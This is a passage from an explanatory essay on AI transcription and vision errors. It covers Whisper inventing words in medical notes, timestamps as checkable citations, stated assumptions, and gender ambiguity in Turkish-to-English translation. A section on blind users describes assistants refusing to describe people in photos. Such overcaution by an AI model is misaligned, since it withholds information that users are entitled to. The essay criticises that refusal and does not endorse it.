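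Citations work better for speech, because a timestamp lets anyone replay the moment and catch words that were transcribed from silence. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper with more accurate timestamps, produced no harmful inventions on recordings from Koenecke and colleagues' study. It did produce repetitions on ten of them, which its developers removed by deleting words that lasted less than 50 milliseconds.

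An assistant can also answer and state its assumption, for example "I've assumed the doctor is a woman." The answer is still useful and the user can correct it, but this works only if the system detects that it made an assumption. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) proposes a score for how much an answer relies on the text versus the picture. Across nine models, an answer that wrongly followed the prior had a higher score than a correct one about 83% of the time. The score is good enough for choosing which answers to check again, but it would miss many errors and flag many correct answers.

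### What caution costs a blind user

When an assistant refuses to describe a person in a photograph, a blind user loses information that a sighted user could get by looking, such as who appears to be in a family picture or what a potential date looks like on a profile page. A wrong guess is also worse for a blind user, who can't check it.

Describing what is visible often avoids the choice. "A person with short grey hair and a beard, in a navy suit" is more detailed than "a man" and assumes less. If the user asks directly, the assistant can answer "probably a man in his sixties, judging by the beard and the grey hair", which separates the guess from the evidence. If the face is out of frame, it may be most helpful to ask for another photograph. Some users will always want a best guess and others only visible features, so it is reasonable to let them set this themselves.

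### Medical notes and translation

Caution matters more when someone else will act on the text. Mei and colleagues cite a news investigation that found Nabla, a note-taking tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits. Koenecke and colleagues give an example of an error that would matter in a medical record. When a speaker mentioned a viral illness, Whisper added a drug called "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

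At that study's average rate of 1.4% per segment, a conversation of 100 segments would contain at least one invention about 76% of the time if errors were independent. This is a rough illustration based on Whisper in 2023, and a medical product may filter out many of the errors. When a cough covers a number, such as a dose, the safest entry is a marked gap with a timestamp, provided the clinic keeps the recording long enough for someone to check it. Filling in the usual dose would be right for most patients but dangerous for the rest, and the doctor who signs the note would have no reason to question it.

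In translation, the target language can force a choice that the original left open. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", so if a witness says "O beni itti" and the English statement reads "He pushed me", the police may look for a man. The translator can write "he or she", or ask the witness. Many translation tools transcribe speech before translating it, so a sentence invented during transcription would appear in fluent English, and a listener who doesn't speak Turkish couldn't tell that it was invented. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that people speaking a second language may get more invented text because they tend to pause more. Their recordings came almost entirely from native English speakers, so someone would need to test this before relying on such a tool for an asylum interview.
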